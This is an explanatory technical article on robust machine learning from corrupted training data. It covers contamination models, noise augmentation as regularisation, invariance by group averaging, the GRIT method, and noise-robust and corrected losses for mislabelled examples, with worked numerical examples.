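# Robust learning from corrupted training data: building in invariance versus optimising for the worst case

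## How training data become corrupted and what that does to a learner

Robust learning is the study of how to fit a good model to data that are partly wrong, as most large data sets are. Sensors drift out of calibration, interference leaves spikes in recordings, annotators mislabel pictures, and attackers sometimes tamper with examples. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of wireless systems, lists all of these problems, but they occur wherever people collect data.

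Robust learning grew out of robust statistics, which Peter Huber formalised in the 1960s, and the theory of optimisation under uncertainty. Its methods fall into two broad families. One assumes that the process that corrupted the data is known and makes the model insensitive to it, while the other assumes only a limit on the damage and prepares for the worst case within that limit. To compare them, we need an exact account of what a learner does with its examples and how those examples can be corrupted.

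### Fitting a model to bad examples

A loss function ℓ(θ, x) gives the cost of using a model with parameters θ on an example x. The clean distribution, written P here, is the probability law from which the training examples would have come without corruption. Ideally the learner would pick the θ with the lowest expected loss under P. Since nobody knows P, the usual substitute is the average loss over the n training examples:

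minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimisation. Every example carries the same weight, 1/n, whether it is sound or not.

In a small example of how corruption affects a learner, someone measures a quantity whose true value is 0 and gets nine sound readings: −1, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. A fault in the instrument then produces a tenth reading of 10. The model is a single number θ, the estimate of the quantity.

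With the squared loss (θ − x)², the average loss is lowest where its derivative, (2/n) Σ (θ − xᵢ), equals zero, which is at the mean. The mean of the nine clean readings is 0, but the outlier raises the mean of all ten to 1.0, as high as the largest clean reading. At θ = 0 the outlier accounts for 100 of the total squared loss of 103.12, and moving θ towards it lowers the total. Moving θ from 0 to 1.0 raises the average loss on the nine clean readings from 0.35 to 1.35.

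With the absolute loss |θ − x|, each reading pulls on θ with the same strength however far away it lies. The total loss is smallest when as many readings lie above θ as below it, which makes θ the median. The faulty reading moves the median from 0 to 0.1 (any value between 0 and 0.2 minimises the loss, and the convention is to take the midpoint). If the faulty reading were 100, the mean would be 10 and the median would still be 0.1.

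The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of corrupted examples that can make its estimate arbitrarily bad. The mean of n examples has a breakdown point of 1/n, so one corrupted example is enough (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*). The median is much more robust. If a fraction ε of the examples is corrupted, the median stays between the ½ − ε and ½ + ε quantiles of the good data, according to Vepakomma's lecture notes, *Robustness in train and test time*.

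More data will not remove the remaining error in the median. Suppose the clean readings follow a normal curve and a share ε of all readings is corrupted and lies far to the right. The median m then satisfies (1 − ε)F(m) = ½, where F(m) is the share of clean readings below m. For ε = 0.1 this gives F(m) = 0.556, which puts the median about 0.14 standard deviations too high, however many readings are collected.

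### From the clean distribution to the data met in use

Contamination is only one reason why a model can disappoint. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, set out the route from the data to the model's use as a chain:

clean distribution → contaminated distribution → finite sample → distribution in use

Errors can arise at three points between the clean distribution and the model's use. First, the training data come from the contaminated distribution, which may differ from the clean one. Second, a finite sample never matches its source exactly, and a model that fits chance features of the sample too closely is overfitted. This error shrinks as the sample grows. Third, the data the model is used on may differ from the clean distribution, which is called distribution shift.

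Contamination happens before the learner chooses its model, and distribution shift happens afterwards, when the model is in use. Blanchet and colleagues treat this as a difference in who moves first. With contamination, the adversary moves first, so the learner can try to infer what the data looked like before they were corrupted. With distribution shift, the learner moves first and must choose a model without knowing how the data will change.

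The two situations can call for opposite treatment of the same example. If the reading of 10 came from a faulty instrument, the right estimate is 0 and the learner should discount the reading. But if the numbers are river levels relative to normal, the 10 is a real flood, and floods are about to become more common, a learner that discounted it would lose its only information about future conditions. The ten numbers are consistent with both explanations. Because the two situations can require opposite treatments, robust statistics handles contamination with min-min methods, which minimise over both the model and plausible corrections of the data, whereas protection against shift involves minimising the maximum loss over possible future conditions.

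### Models of contamination

The theory uses the term "adversary" as shorthand for the worst corruption possible under stated rules, whether or not a real person is tampering with the data. These rules distinguish one corruption model from another.

Huber's contamination model, from 1964, is the oldest in common use. The training data come from the mixture

P̄ = (1 − ε)P + εH

where H may be any distribution at all. Each example is independently sound with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from H. An instrument that fails at random one time in ten, whatever it happens to be measuring, fits this description. The number of bad readings is then itself random. Ten readings at ε = 0.1 contain one bad reading on average, and there is a 35% chance that they contain none.

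Huber's adversary can add bad examples but cannot remove good ones. To lift that restriction we need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event B:

TV(P, Q) = max over B of |P(B) − Q(B)|

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the smallest share of probability mass that must be replaced to turn P into Q. Total variation contamination lets the training data come from any distribution within distance ε of the clean one. For example, a data logger might record 0 whenever a reading exceeds the sensor's range, so that the highest tenth of the readings disappears. No Huber mixture with ε = 0.1 can produce this, because it keeps at least nine tenths of the clean probability of every event, including high readings. Total variation contamination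 is therefore strictly stronger than Huber contamination, as the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) points out.

In the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects a clean sample of n examples drawn from P, then replaces a fraction ε of them with arbitrary ones. Someone who can read a shared data set before choosing which entries to alter has this power. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) identifies two advantages over Huber's adversary: this one can see the sample, and it can remove points as well as add them. Both matter even with nine readings. An adversary who replaces the lowest reading, −1, with 10 raises the median to 0.2, twice as far as adding the outlier without removing anything would. In classification, the adversary may change both inputs and labels, which theorists call the nasty model.

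How much the adversary can see is as important as how much it can change. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) distinguishes the adaptive adversary of strong contamination from an oblivious one, which must choose which examples to corrupt, and how, before seeing the sample. A learner can sometimes tolerate far more corruption from an oblivious adversary. In linear regression, accurate estimation is possible under one form of oblivious corruption even when most of the observations are outliers, given enough data, according to *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025). Under strong contamination, ε must stay below one half, because otherwise the planted examples could be mistaken for the real population.

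Sources differ on who introduced which model. The regression paper credits Huber with the total variation version in 1965, while *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) credits Donoho and Liu in 1988. The regression paper dates strong contamination to 2016. According to *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019), Donoho and Liu's work also includes an adversary who alters the sample itself.

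### Small errors everywhere, and wrong labels

Contamination leaves most examples untouched. A badly calibrated scale does the reverse: it disturbs every reading, each by a little. Rounding has the same character. For such local perturbation the natural measure is the Wasserstein distance, which treats a distribution as a heap of material and asks for the cheapest way to reshape it into another:

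W₁(P, Q) = min over couplings of E‖X − Y‖

A coupling is a plan for moving the probability mass of P to form Q, and the expectation is the average distance the mass moves under that plan. Wasserstein-bounded corruption lets the adversary move any or all of the data, provided the average distance is at most ρ.

The nine clean readings show how differently the two distances grade the same damage.

| Change to the nine clean readings | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance | New mean | New median |
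|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a tenth reading at 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Add a tenth reading at 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Overwrite −1 with 10 | 0.11 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.2 |
| Raise every reading by 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Total variation distance depends on how much mass moved but not on how far. A shift of 0.1 in every reading therefore gives the largest possible value, the same as replacing all the data. Wasserstein distance multiplies mass by the distance it moved, so the same shift gives a small value and a single remote outlier gives a large one.

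Zhu and colleagues show that under total variation contamination, moving a tiny share of the mass far enough away can change the mean by any amount, so no method can recover the mean without some assumption about the clean distribution, such as a limit on its tails. Under a Wasserstein limit ρ, the mean can shift by at most ρ, so the ordinary average is good enough. The mean square can still grow without limit, because an adversary can use the whole budget on a few points. Moving a share ρ/M of the mass out to a distance M uses about ρ of the budget and adds about ρM to the mean square, which grows with M. Least-squares regression has the same problem because it depends on mean squares.

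A continuous distribution and a finite sample from it share no mass, so the total variation distance between them is 1 however large the sample. A limit on total variation therefore makes sense between two populations, or between a sample before and after tampering, but not between a population and its own sample.

A data set can have both kinds of damage at once. Nietert and colleagues study an adversary who replaces a fraction ε of the examples and moves the rest by a limited average distance.

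In random label noise, each label flips to a wrong value with some probability η, independently of the example and of the other labels. A tired annotator who mislabels one picture in five, regardless of what it shows, roughly fits this description. With two classes, this is a special case of Huber's model, with ε = η and H equal to the clean distribution with its labels reversed. The noise is mild because no adversary chooses which labels to change. At η = 0.2, about four fifths of the pictures of any given breed of dog keep the right label. An adversary allowed to change the same number of labels could mislabel every picture of one rare breed, leaving no correct example of it.

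### Two ways to respond

In *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations*, Boushehrian and Najafi (2025) analyse learning under two assumptions that match the two families of method. In both, the learner sees X + ζ in place of X. Under the first, each disturbance ζ is drawn independently from a fixed noise distribution. Under the second, an adversary chooses ζ for up to s of the examples and can change each coordinate by at most C.

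An invariance-based method requires the designer to know the corruption process in advance, including the kinds of noise, their strength and their frequency. Given a perturbation distribution, the law from which the random changes are drawn, the method keeps the model's predictions, or the best solution to the training problem, the same under those changes. It is judged by average performance over the perturbations that actually occur, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) contrasts with worst-case performance. For wrong labels, the designer must know how each label turns into others. *A Theory of Data Corruption* treats many corruption processes as Markov kernels, rules that assign to each clean example the probabilities of its corrupted versions, though some, such as selection bias, do not fit that form. When the perturbation acts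 on the input, the designer must also know that it leaves the correct answer unchanged. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) explains that this assumption is reasonable only for a restricted set of perturbations and for inputs at some distance from the boundary between classes. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it will occasionally turn an input into something that deserves a different label, and an input close enough to a boundary can cross it after the smallest change.

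A minimax method makes no claim about how the damage arises. It fixes a limit and minimises the largest loss that an adversary can cause within it. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the best-known form, the adversary picks a distribution Q from an ambiguity set B around the training data, and the learner solves

minimise over θ: max over Q in B of E_Q[ℓ(θ, x)]

The designer does not need to know the noise process, but must choose the distance that defines the set. A limit of 0.1 in total variation permits an outlier at any distance, while a limit of 0.1 in Wasserstein distance permits a small error in every reading. The designer must also choose the size of the limit, which Li and colleagues treat as fixed without inspecting the training data. Finally, the designer must decide which arrow of the chain the adversary represents, because a set B that represents future shift does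 not represent past contamination, and DRO is sensitive to outliers already in the training data.

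## Teaching a model to ignore a known kind of perturbation

Suppose the designer can write down the perturbation distribution. A sensor adds Gaussian noise of known variance, say, or a camera may catch the same object at any angle. The designer can then train on perturbed versions of every example and average the loss over them. If Π is the perturbation distribution and T a random change drawn from it, the objective is

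minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ E_{T∼Π}[ℓ(θ, T(xᵢ))]

Empirical risk minimisation is the special case in which T changes nothing. In practice, instead of computing the expectation exactly, the training algorithm draws a fresh T each time it reaches an example and takes a step on the changed version. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) point out in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that these steps are, on average, steps on the objective above. This procedure, called data augmentation, is routine in deep learning. It changes each example but keeps its weight at 1/n, which will matter when some examples are bad.

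### Input noise as a penalty on steep models

The simplest case is a linear model w·x + b that predicts a target y from an input x, with squared loss. Add noise ζ to the input, with mean zero, variance σ² in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. The loss becomes

(w·(x + ζ) + b − y)² = (w·x + b − y)² + 2(w·x + b − y)(w·ζ) + (w·ζ)²

Averaged over the noise, the middle term vanishes and the last one equals σ²‖w‖². The objective is therefore

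(1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + σ²‖w‖²

This is ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. The weights determine how strongly the output responds to the input, so large weights amplify noise in the input.

For a curved model f the calculation needs an approximation. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expanded f in powers of the noise and kept terms up to the second order. For a single output this gives

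E[(f(x + ζ) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²[‖∇f(x)‖² + (f(x) − y)Δf(x)]

where ∇f is the slope of f in each direction of the input and Δf is the sum of its second derivatives. (Bishop's printed formula halves the last term, a slip that does not affect his conclusion.) The last term is awkward because it can be negative without limit. Bishop's main result is that it drops out. Without noise, the best f predicts the average target for each input, and small noise changes this solution only by an amount of order σ². At the solution, then, f(x) − y averages to something of order σ², and multiplying by the σ² in front leaves a term of order σ⁴. What remains is a penalty on the squared slope.

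The argument requires small noise, plenty of data and a model flexible enough to match the average target. In the linear model, the second derivatives are zero, so the result holds exactly for noise of any size.

For classifiers that output a probability p and use the cross-entropy loss, Bishop derives a similar penalty, ‖∇p‖²/(p(1 − p)). If p is the logistic function of a score a, the penalty equals p(1 − p)‖∇a‖². For a given slope of the score, this is largest at p = ½, so noise flattens the score mainly near the boundary between the classes.

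### Clouds, tangents and pairs

Empirical risk minimisation in effect treats the data distribution as n spikes, one at each example. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, develop a principle of Vladimir Vapnik's that replaces each spike with a small cloud of probability P_{xᵢ} around the example and keeps its label:

R(f) = (1/n) Σ ∫ ℓ(f(x), yᵢ) dP_{xᵢ}(x)

The designer encodes knowledge of the perturbation in the shape of the cloud around each training point. With a linear model, round Gaussian clouds again give ridge regression. Clouds stretched along the path that an image follows as it rotates give augmentation by rotation.

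The clouds need not all have the same width. In an early test on breast-cancer records, Chapelle and colleagues made the cloud around each example wider where its neighbours were further away. With ten training examples, the error was 9.6% for a linear classifier with these clouds, 10.8% for one with clouds of a fixed width, and 11.1% for a standard support vector machine. With eighty examples, the errors were 3.7%, 3.9% and 4.0% respectively, so the clouds helped most when data were scarce. The researchers said they lacked a full theory of why the method worked, and *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018) later supplied bounds on its error. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, belongs to the same line of work, as do methods that optimise the perturbation distribution.

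Making many slightly altered copies is inefficient, because each copy adds little information to the original. Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, avoid the copies. They rotate an image by a tiny angle, subtract the original and divide by the angle. The result is a tangent vector, which gives the direction in which the image starts to move as it turns. Training then adds a penalty on the slope of the model along that direction:

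μ Σ ‖∂f(s(α, xᵢ))/∂α at α = 0‖²

Here s(α, x) is the image x rotated by α, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Gaussian noise penalises the slope equally in all directions, whereas the tangent penalty does not penalise it in the directions that separate one class from another.

Simard and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small network that had to learn a function with three flat stretches. With distorted copies, training settled after about 8,000 passes through the data. With the tangent penalty, it took 1,300 passes and each pass required less computation, so training was about ten times faster overall. The designer could also make the penalty very strong. Regularisation with distorted copies is more limited, because making it stronger requires larger distortions, and the right answer stays the same only under small ones.

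A designer who cannot write a transformation as a formula may still be able to collect pairs (xⱼ, xⱼ′) that ought to receive the same prediction, such as two photographs of one object. Training then adds a penalty on the difference between the predictions:

(λ/k) Σ (f(xⱼ) − f(xⱼ′))²

where k is the number of pairs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The pairs need no labels. If each xⱼ′ is simply xⱼ plus Gaussian noise and the model is linear, the penalty averages to λσ²‖w‖², which is ridge regression once more.

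### When averaging over a group reduces variance

The methods so far encourage invariance without guaranteeing it. For some sets of transformations a designer can guarantee it by averaging the finished predictor:

f̄(x) = E_g[f(gx)]

where g is drawn uniformly from a group. A group is a set of transformations in which any two can be combined, and any one undone, without leaving the set. Rotations through all angles form a group. If the input first turns by some h, the average runs over the same rotations in a different order, so f̄ does not change.

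*Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) notes that averaging over a set of transformations that is not a group gives only approximate invariance, though it can come very close. Rotations between −30 and 30 degrees are not a group, because two turns of 20 degrees make one of 40. Turning the input by 10 degrees shifts the averaged range to −20 to 40 degrees, which shares only 50 of its 60 degrees with the original range, so the prediction can change.

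Chen and colleagues prove when averaging helps. Their condition is that gX has the same distribution as X for every g in the group (or almost every g, if the group is infinite). Under that condition, for any function f with finite variance,

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)]

and the mean of f̄(X) equals the mean of f(X). The proof uses orbits. The orbit of x is the set of all points that the group can move it to, such as one picture at every angle. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes sampling from an invariant distribution as a process in two stages: draw an orbit, then draw a point on it. Given the orbit, f̄ is the average of f over the second stage. The formula is then the law of total variance, which splits the variance of f into variation between orbits and variation within them. Averaging removes the variation within orbits.

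The function f can be a loss, a gradient or an estimator. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) applies the split to the average training loss, treated as an estimate of the true loss. When f is an estimator, averaging it over the group leaves its bias unchanged and cannot raise its variance, so its mean squared error cannot rise. Chen and colleagues illustrated the gain with vectors of 100 noisy coordinates whose distribution stayed the same when the coordinates were reversed. Averaging each vector with its reversal halved the mean squared error.

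*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) shows that building a symmetry into a linear model strictly lowers its expected error on new data if the true relationship has that symmetry. Lower variance in an estimate would not by itself establish this improvement in prediction. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) analyses the gain from averaging a kernel predictor, a flexible model that predicts from similarity to the training examples.

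Added noise never satisfies the invariance condition exactly, since x + ζ always has a larger variance than x. Some estimators do not need exact invariance, however. *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes* (Huang, Orbanz and Austern, 2022) shows that augmentation lowers the variance of a simple average if and only if the transformations do not increase the variance of the data.

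For other estimators, exact invariance is not always enough to reduce variance. The guarantee for a general estimator applies when the analyst computes it separately on each transformed data set and averages the results, but practitioners usually pool all the transformed examples and fit once. Chen and colleagues also have variance results for pooled fits, under further conditions on the loss. However, Huang and colleagues show that pooling can raise the variance of an estimator that is not a simple average, with ridge regression as one example.

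The number of copies also matters. Huang and colleagues studied linear regression with d input variables, n examples and k transformed copies of each example. Augmentation stabilised the fit when d was close to n, but made the error grow without limit when d was close to nk. In their simulation with five copies per example, a new peak in the error appeared at d = 5n.

### Outliers and noise already in the data

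Contamination does harm mainly by adding bias, which group averaging does not change. Suppose two identical sensors measure a quantity whose true value is 0, and each independently gives a faulty reading of 10 one time in ten. Swapping the sensors does not change the joint distribution of their readings, so the theorem applies, and averaging their readings halves the variance. The expected value of the average is still 1.0, because both sensors err in the same direction.

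Noise augmentation is no better against the outlier among the ten readings, nine sound ones centred on 0 and a faulty 10. With squared loss and zero-mean noise of variance σ²,

E[(θ − x − ζ)²] = (θ − x)² + σ²

The extra σ² does not depend on θ, so the best estimate is still the mean, 1.0. Augmentation produces noisy copies of the faulty reading centred on 10, and together they affect the estimate exactly as much as the original did. With a finite number of copies, the estimate also varies randomly. If one noisy copy with σ = 1 replaces each reading, the estimate varies around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.32.

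Noise augmentation makes the absolute loss less robust. Without noise, every reading pulls on the estimate θ with equal strength, which keeps the median at 0.1. With noise, a reading close to θ has copies on both sides, whose pulls partly cancel, while the copies of the distant outlier all still pull the same way. The estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.16 with σ = 1, and to about 0.89 with σ = 10, which is most of the way to the mean.

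A second failure arises when the training inputs are themselves noisy, which statisticians call the errors-in-variables problem. Suppose a target depends on a true input z through y = 2z, and z has mean 0 and variance 1. The instrument records x = z + u, where u is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25. With plenty of data, least squares gives the slope

covariance of x and y / variance of x = 2 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6

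The noise spreads the inputs out without changing the targets, which makes the fitted line too flat. (Noise in y would not bias the slope.)

A designer who knows that the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.25 might augment the data with that very noise. The augmented inputs have variance 1.5, and the slope falls to 2/1.5 = 1.33. Augmentation adds a second dose of noise to inputs that already have one. To undo the noise, the designer has to subtract its known variance:

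2 / (1.25 − 0.25) = 2

This amounts to minimising the average squared error minus 0.25w², a ridge penalty with its sign reversed. Knowing the perturbation is enough to recover the true slope if the designer uses that knowledge to correct the loss. Some losses can likewise keep the best solution unchanged when data are mislabelled. The reversed penalty is less stable than the ordinary one because the measured variance of x in a small sample may be only just above 0.25, which makes the estimate enormous.

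Whether 2 is the best slope depends on the inputs the model will receive. If those inputs contain noise of variance v, the expected squared error of a slope w is (2 − w)² + vw².

| Slope | Error with clean inputs (v = 0) | Error with v = 0.25 | Error with v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (noise variance subtracted) | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.6 (ordinary fit) | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 1.33 (augmented fit) | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.33 |

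If the deployed model gets its inputs from the same instrument, the ordinary fit is already the best one, because it was trained on readings with the same noise. The augmented fit is right only when the inputs in deployment are noisier than those in training by exactly the amount augmentation added. Augmentation therefore prepares a model for a known kind of distribution shift. If the training inputs had been clean, augmenting them with noise of variance 0.25 would have given a slope of 1.6, which is right for an instrument with that much noise.

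### The wrong perturbation

The designer can be wrong about the size of the perturbation. In the regression above, a designer who believes the noise variance is 0.5 will subtract too much and get a slope of 2.67. One who believes it is 0.1 will get 1.74.

Chen and colleagues show that when a symmetry holds only approximately, averaging over it lowers the variance but introduces a bias, whose size depends on the Wasserstein distance between the data and their transformed copies. Suppose the two sensors are never faulty but measure slightly different quantities, with means of 0 and 0.4. Averaging over swaps gives an estimate of 0.2 for both, which adds a squared bias of 0.04. If each reading has variance 1, the mean of n readings from one sensor has variance 1/n, and averaging over swaps halves it. This reduction, 1/(2n), exceeds 0.04 only when n is 12 or less. Averaging over an approximate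 symmetry can therefore reduce the error on a small data set but increase it on a large one.

The worst mistake is to use a transformation that changes the correct answer. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9. Suppose a data set holds equal numbers of 6s and 9s, and augmentation turns each image upside down half the time while keeping its label. Each shape then appears equally often with both labels, so the model can do no better than give each digit a probability of one half.

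This failure is easy to miss because the images as a whole look much the same before and after the half-turns. For labelled data, Chen and colleagues therefore require the pair (gX, Y) to have the same distribution as (X, Y), which means that the images within each class must have the same distribution before and after the transformation. Small tilts of a 6 nearly satisfy this condition, but half-turns do not.

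Designers can also leave out a perturbation that matters. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) that the accuracy of image networks often dropped by as much as 30–40% on naturally degraded pictures. They describe unusual weather and lighting as so rare that a training set is unlikely to contain them, so the designer has to think of them in advance.

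### Learning what to ignore from noisy pairs

The perturbation can be learned from pairs of examples, but the pairs contain errors too. Two photographs meant to differ only in their background, for example, may also differ in pose or lighting. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025, since revised) presents a method designed for a limited number of such imperfect pairs.

GRIT starts from a pretrained network that stays fixed and turns each input into a list of d features. It then takes four steps:

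1. Compute the difference δⱼ between the features of the two members of each pair.
2. Form the matrix (1/k) Σ δⱼδⱼᵀ, which records how strongly the pairs vary in each direction.
3. Find the r directions in which they vary most, and remove those directions from the features of every training example.
4. Fit a predictor to what is left, using any training objective.

Removing directions makes the predictor ignore movement along them, whereas the penalty on prediction differences discourages sensitivity to every direction in proportion to how much the pairs vary there. If errors in the pairs have variance σ² in every direction, they add λσ²‖w‖² to the penalty on average. This shrinks the weights just as input noise does, including the weights on useful features.

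The theory of GRIT assumes that the features contain a stable part, whose relationship to the label is the same in training and in use, and an unstable part to remove. Bai and colleagues bound the error on shifted data. In their bound for GRIT, the cost of misjudging the directions depends on the ratio of the pair noise to the signal in the weakest unstable direction, and falls roughly as 1/√k once there are more pairs than features. Their bound for the penalty includes the terms

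λσ²‖w*‖²/2 + ρ²/(8λ(g + σ²))

where w* is the best predictor that uses only stable features, ρ is the size of the shift and g is the strength of the signal in the weakest unstable direction. A larger λ shrinks the second term and enlarges the first. Even with the best λ, their sum is ρσ‖w*‖/(2√(g + σ²)), which more pairs do not reduce.

An experiment on handwritten digits with artificial colour cues is consistent with this. The penalty was competitive with GRIT when there were few pairs, but with 4,096 pairs GRIT reached 80.0% accuracy and the penalty 71.4%.

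The main tests used three image collections in which the training labels correlate with irrelevant factors. These are the digit's colour in the coloured digits, a land or water background in the bird pictures, and both the background and a second object in the car pictures. Bai and colleagues built 256 pairs for the digits, each showing one digit in both colours, and 240 for the birds, each showing one bird on both backgrounds. For the cars, they divided 256 pairs between the two irrelevant factors. All the features came from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, and the results are averages over ten training runs.

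| Test and training objective | No pairs | Difference penalty | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, empirical risk minimisation | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| Birds, empirical risk minimisation | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Birds, GroupDRO | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| Cars, 256 background pairs | 20.4% | 52.9% | 56.7% |
| Cars, 256 object pairs | 20.4% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| Cars, 128 pairs of each kind | 20.4% | 68.3% | 71.9% |

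The figures for birds and cars are accuracies on the worst-off group, such as water birds on land. Across eight training objectives on the digits and the birds, GRIT always beat training without pairs, and it beat the penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons. Some of those margins are small. GRIT adds only about two points to GroupDRO, an objective that already uses group labels in training to minimise the loss on the worst-off group, and the difference between GRIT and the penalty under GroupDRO could be due to chance.

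Training on pairs that cover only one perturbation can make a model less robust to another. In the car experiment, training with background pairs alone raised accuracy after a change of background from 45.4% to 88.5%, but lowered accuracy after a change of the second object from 76.0% to 68.4%. The predictor probably relied more on the second object when it could no longer use the background as a shortcut. Training with both kinds of pairs improved both accuracies.

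These results depend on good pairs and informative validation data. Bai and colleagues constructed the pairs themselves, and they used validation data with group labels or held-out colours to choose how many directions to remove. Mixing the two kinds of pair helped less when the validation data for the cars was more like the training data.

GRIT tolerates noise in the pairs, but its guarantee assumes that large errors are very rare, and one grossly wrong pair can change which directions it removes. The matrix in the second step squares every difference, as squared loss does. With 256 pairs, a faulty pair whose features differ by a distance of L adds L²/256 to the variation in its direction. If the weakest direction that GRIT should remove has a variation of 1, the faulty pair's direction can take its place when L is above 16. GRIT would then remove a direction that may be useful and keep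 one that it should have removed.

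## Loss functions whose best solution survives mislabelled data

In the regression with noisy inputs, subtracting the known noise variance from the loss brought the fitted slope back to its true value of 2. The fitted model still responded to noise in its inputs, but the model with the lowest expected loss was now the same whether the training data was corrupted or clean. This invariance to a change in the whole data distribution differs from the kind augmentation aims for, where a prediction stays the same when one input changes. Researchers have studied invariance to changes in the distribution most closely for wrong labels.

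### Losses that random flips only rescale

Suppose there are two classes and random label noise flips each training label with probability η. Let R be a model's risk, meaning its expected loss on clean data. A loss is symmetric if, whatever the model predicts, the losses for the two possible labels add up to a constant C. A flip then changes the loss from ℓ to C − ℓ, so the risk on noisy data is

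(1 − η)R + η(C − R) = (1 − 2η)R + ηC

If η is below one half, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so the model with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk, and the learner does not need to know η.

The absolute loss is symmetric because its values for the two possible labels always add up to 1. If a classifier gives probability p to the observed label, the loss is 1 − p, and with the other label it would be p. Cross-entropy, −log p, is not symmetric because the corresponding sum, −log p − log(1 − p), grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

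Suppose that 30% of a large set of cat pictures carry the label "dog", and a model must assign them all the same probability p of "cat". The expected absolute loss is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, as it would be with correct labels. Expected cross-entropy is lowest at p = 0.7. The model would classify the pictures as cats at either value, but the choice of loss can change the classification when a model cannot set the probability for each input separately.

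Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the condition to k classes: the losses for all k possible labels must add up to a constant. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, the noisy risk is

(1 − ηk/(k − 1))R + ηC/(k − 1)

The best model stays the same for any η below (k − 1)/k, which is 90% for ten classes. Below that rate, the correct label is still the most common one. When 60% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits were replaced with wrong ones, a model trained with the absolute loss reached 98.0% accuracy on clean test digits, compared with 58.9% for one trained with cross-entropy.

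If some classes are mislabelled more often than others, Ghosh and colleagues need stronger assumptions. In every class the correct label must be more common than any single wrong one, and some model must achieve zero loss on the clean data.

### Undoing known flips

A designer who knows how often labels are flipped can correct losses that are not symmetric. Natarajan and colleagues gave the method for two classes in 2013, and *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended it to many classes.

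The corrected loss is a times the loss on the observed label minus b times the loss on the other label. To find a and b, let t be the true label and t′ the other one. Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss is

(1 − η)[aℓ(t) − bℓ(t′)] + η[aℓ(t′) − bℓ(t)]

This should equal ℓ(t), so the total weight on ℓ(t) must be 1 and the total weight on ℓ(t′) must be 0. The solution is

a = (1 − η)/(1 − 2η) and b = η/(1 − 2η)

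At η = 0.3, a is 1.75 and b is 0.75. The weight on the true label is then 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1, and the weight on the other label is 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0, so the corrected loss is unbiased. The same weights work for preference pairs when annotators have reversed some rankings.

If the loss ℓ is symmetric, the corrected loss is ℓ/(1 − 2η) minus a constant. This only rescales and shifts the original loss, which is why symmetric losses work without the correction.

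The corrected loss is right only on average over the label flips. For a given example, it takes one of two values, depending on whether the label was flipped. These values differ by D/(1 − 2η), where D is the difference between ℓ(t) and ℓ(t′), so the flips add a variance of η(1 − η)D²/(1 − 2η)².

| Flip rate η | Weight on observed label | Weight on other label | Variance from flips, as a multiple of D² |
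|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 24.75 |

At a flip rate of 0.45, the learner needs about 19 times as many examples as at 0.3 to reduce this variance to the same level. At 0.5, the labels carry no information and the weights are infinite. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) measures the added difficulty as the ratio of the largest corrected loss to the largest original loss. For a loss that ranges from 0 to 1, this ratio is the weight on the observed label.

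With many classes, the designer needs a matrix T whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of class i receives label j. Multiplying the list of losses for all classes by the inverse of T gives the corrected losses, a method Patrini and colleagues call backward correction. It works whenever T has an inverse, even if most labels in a class are wrong.

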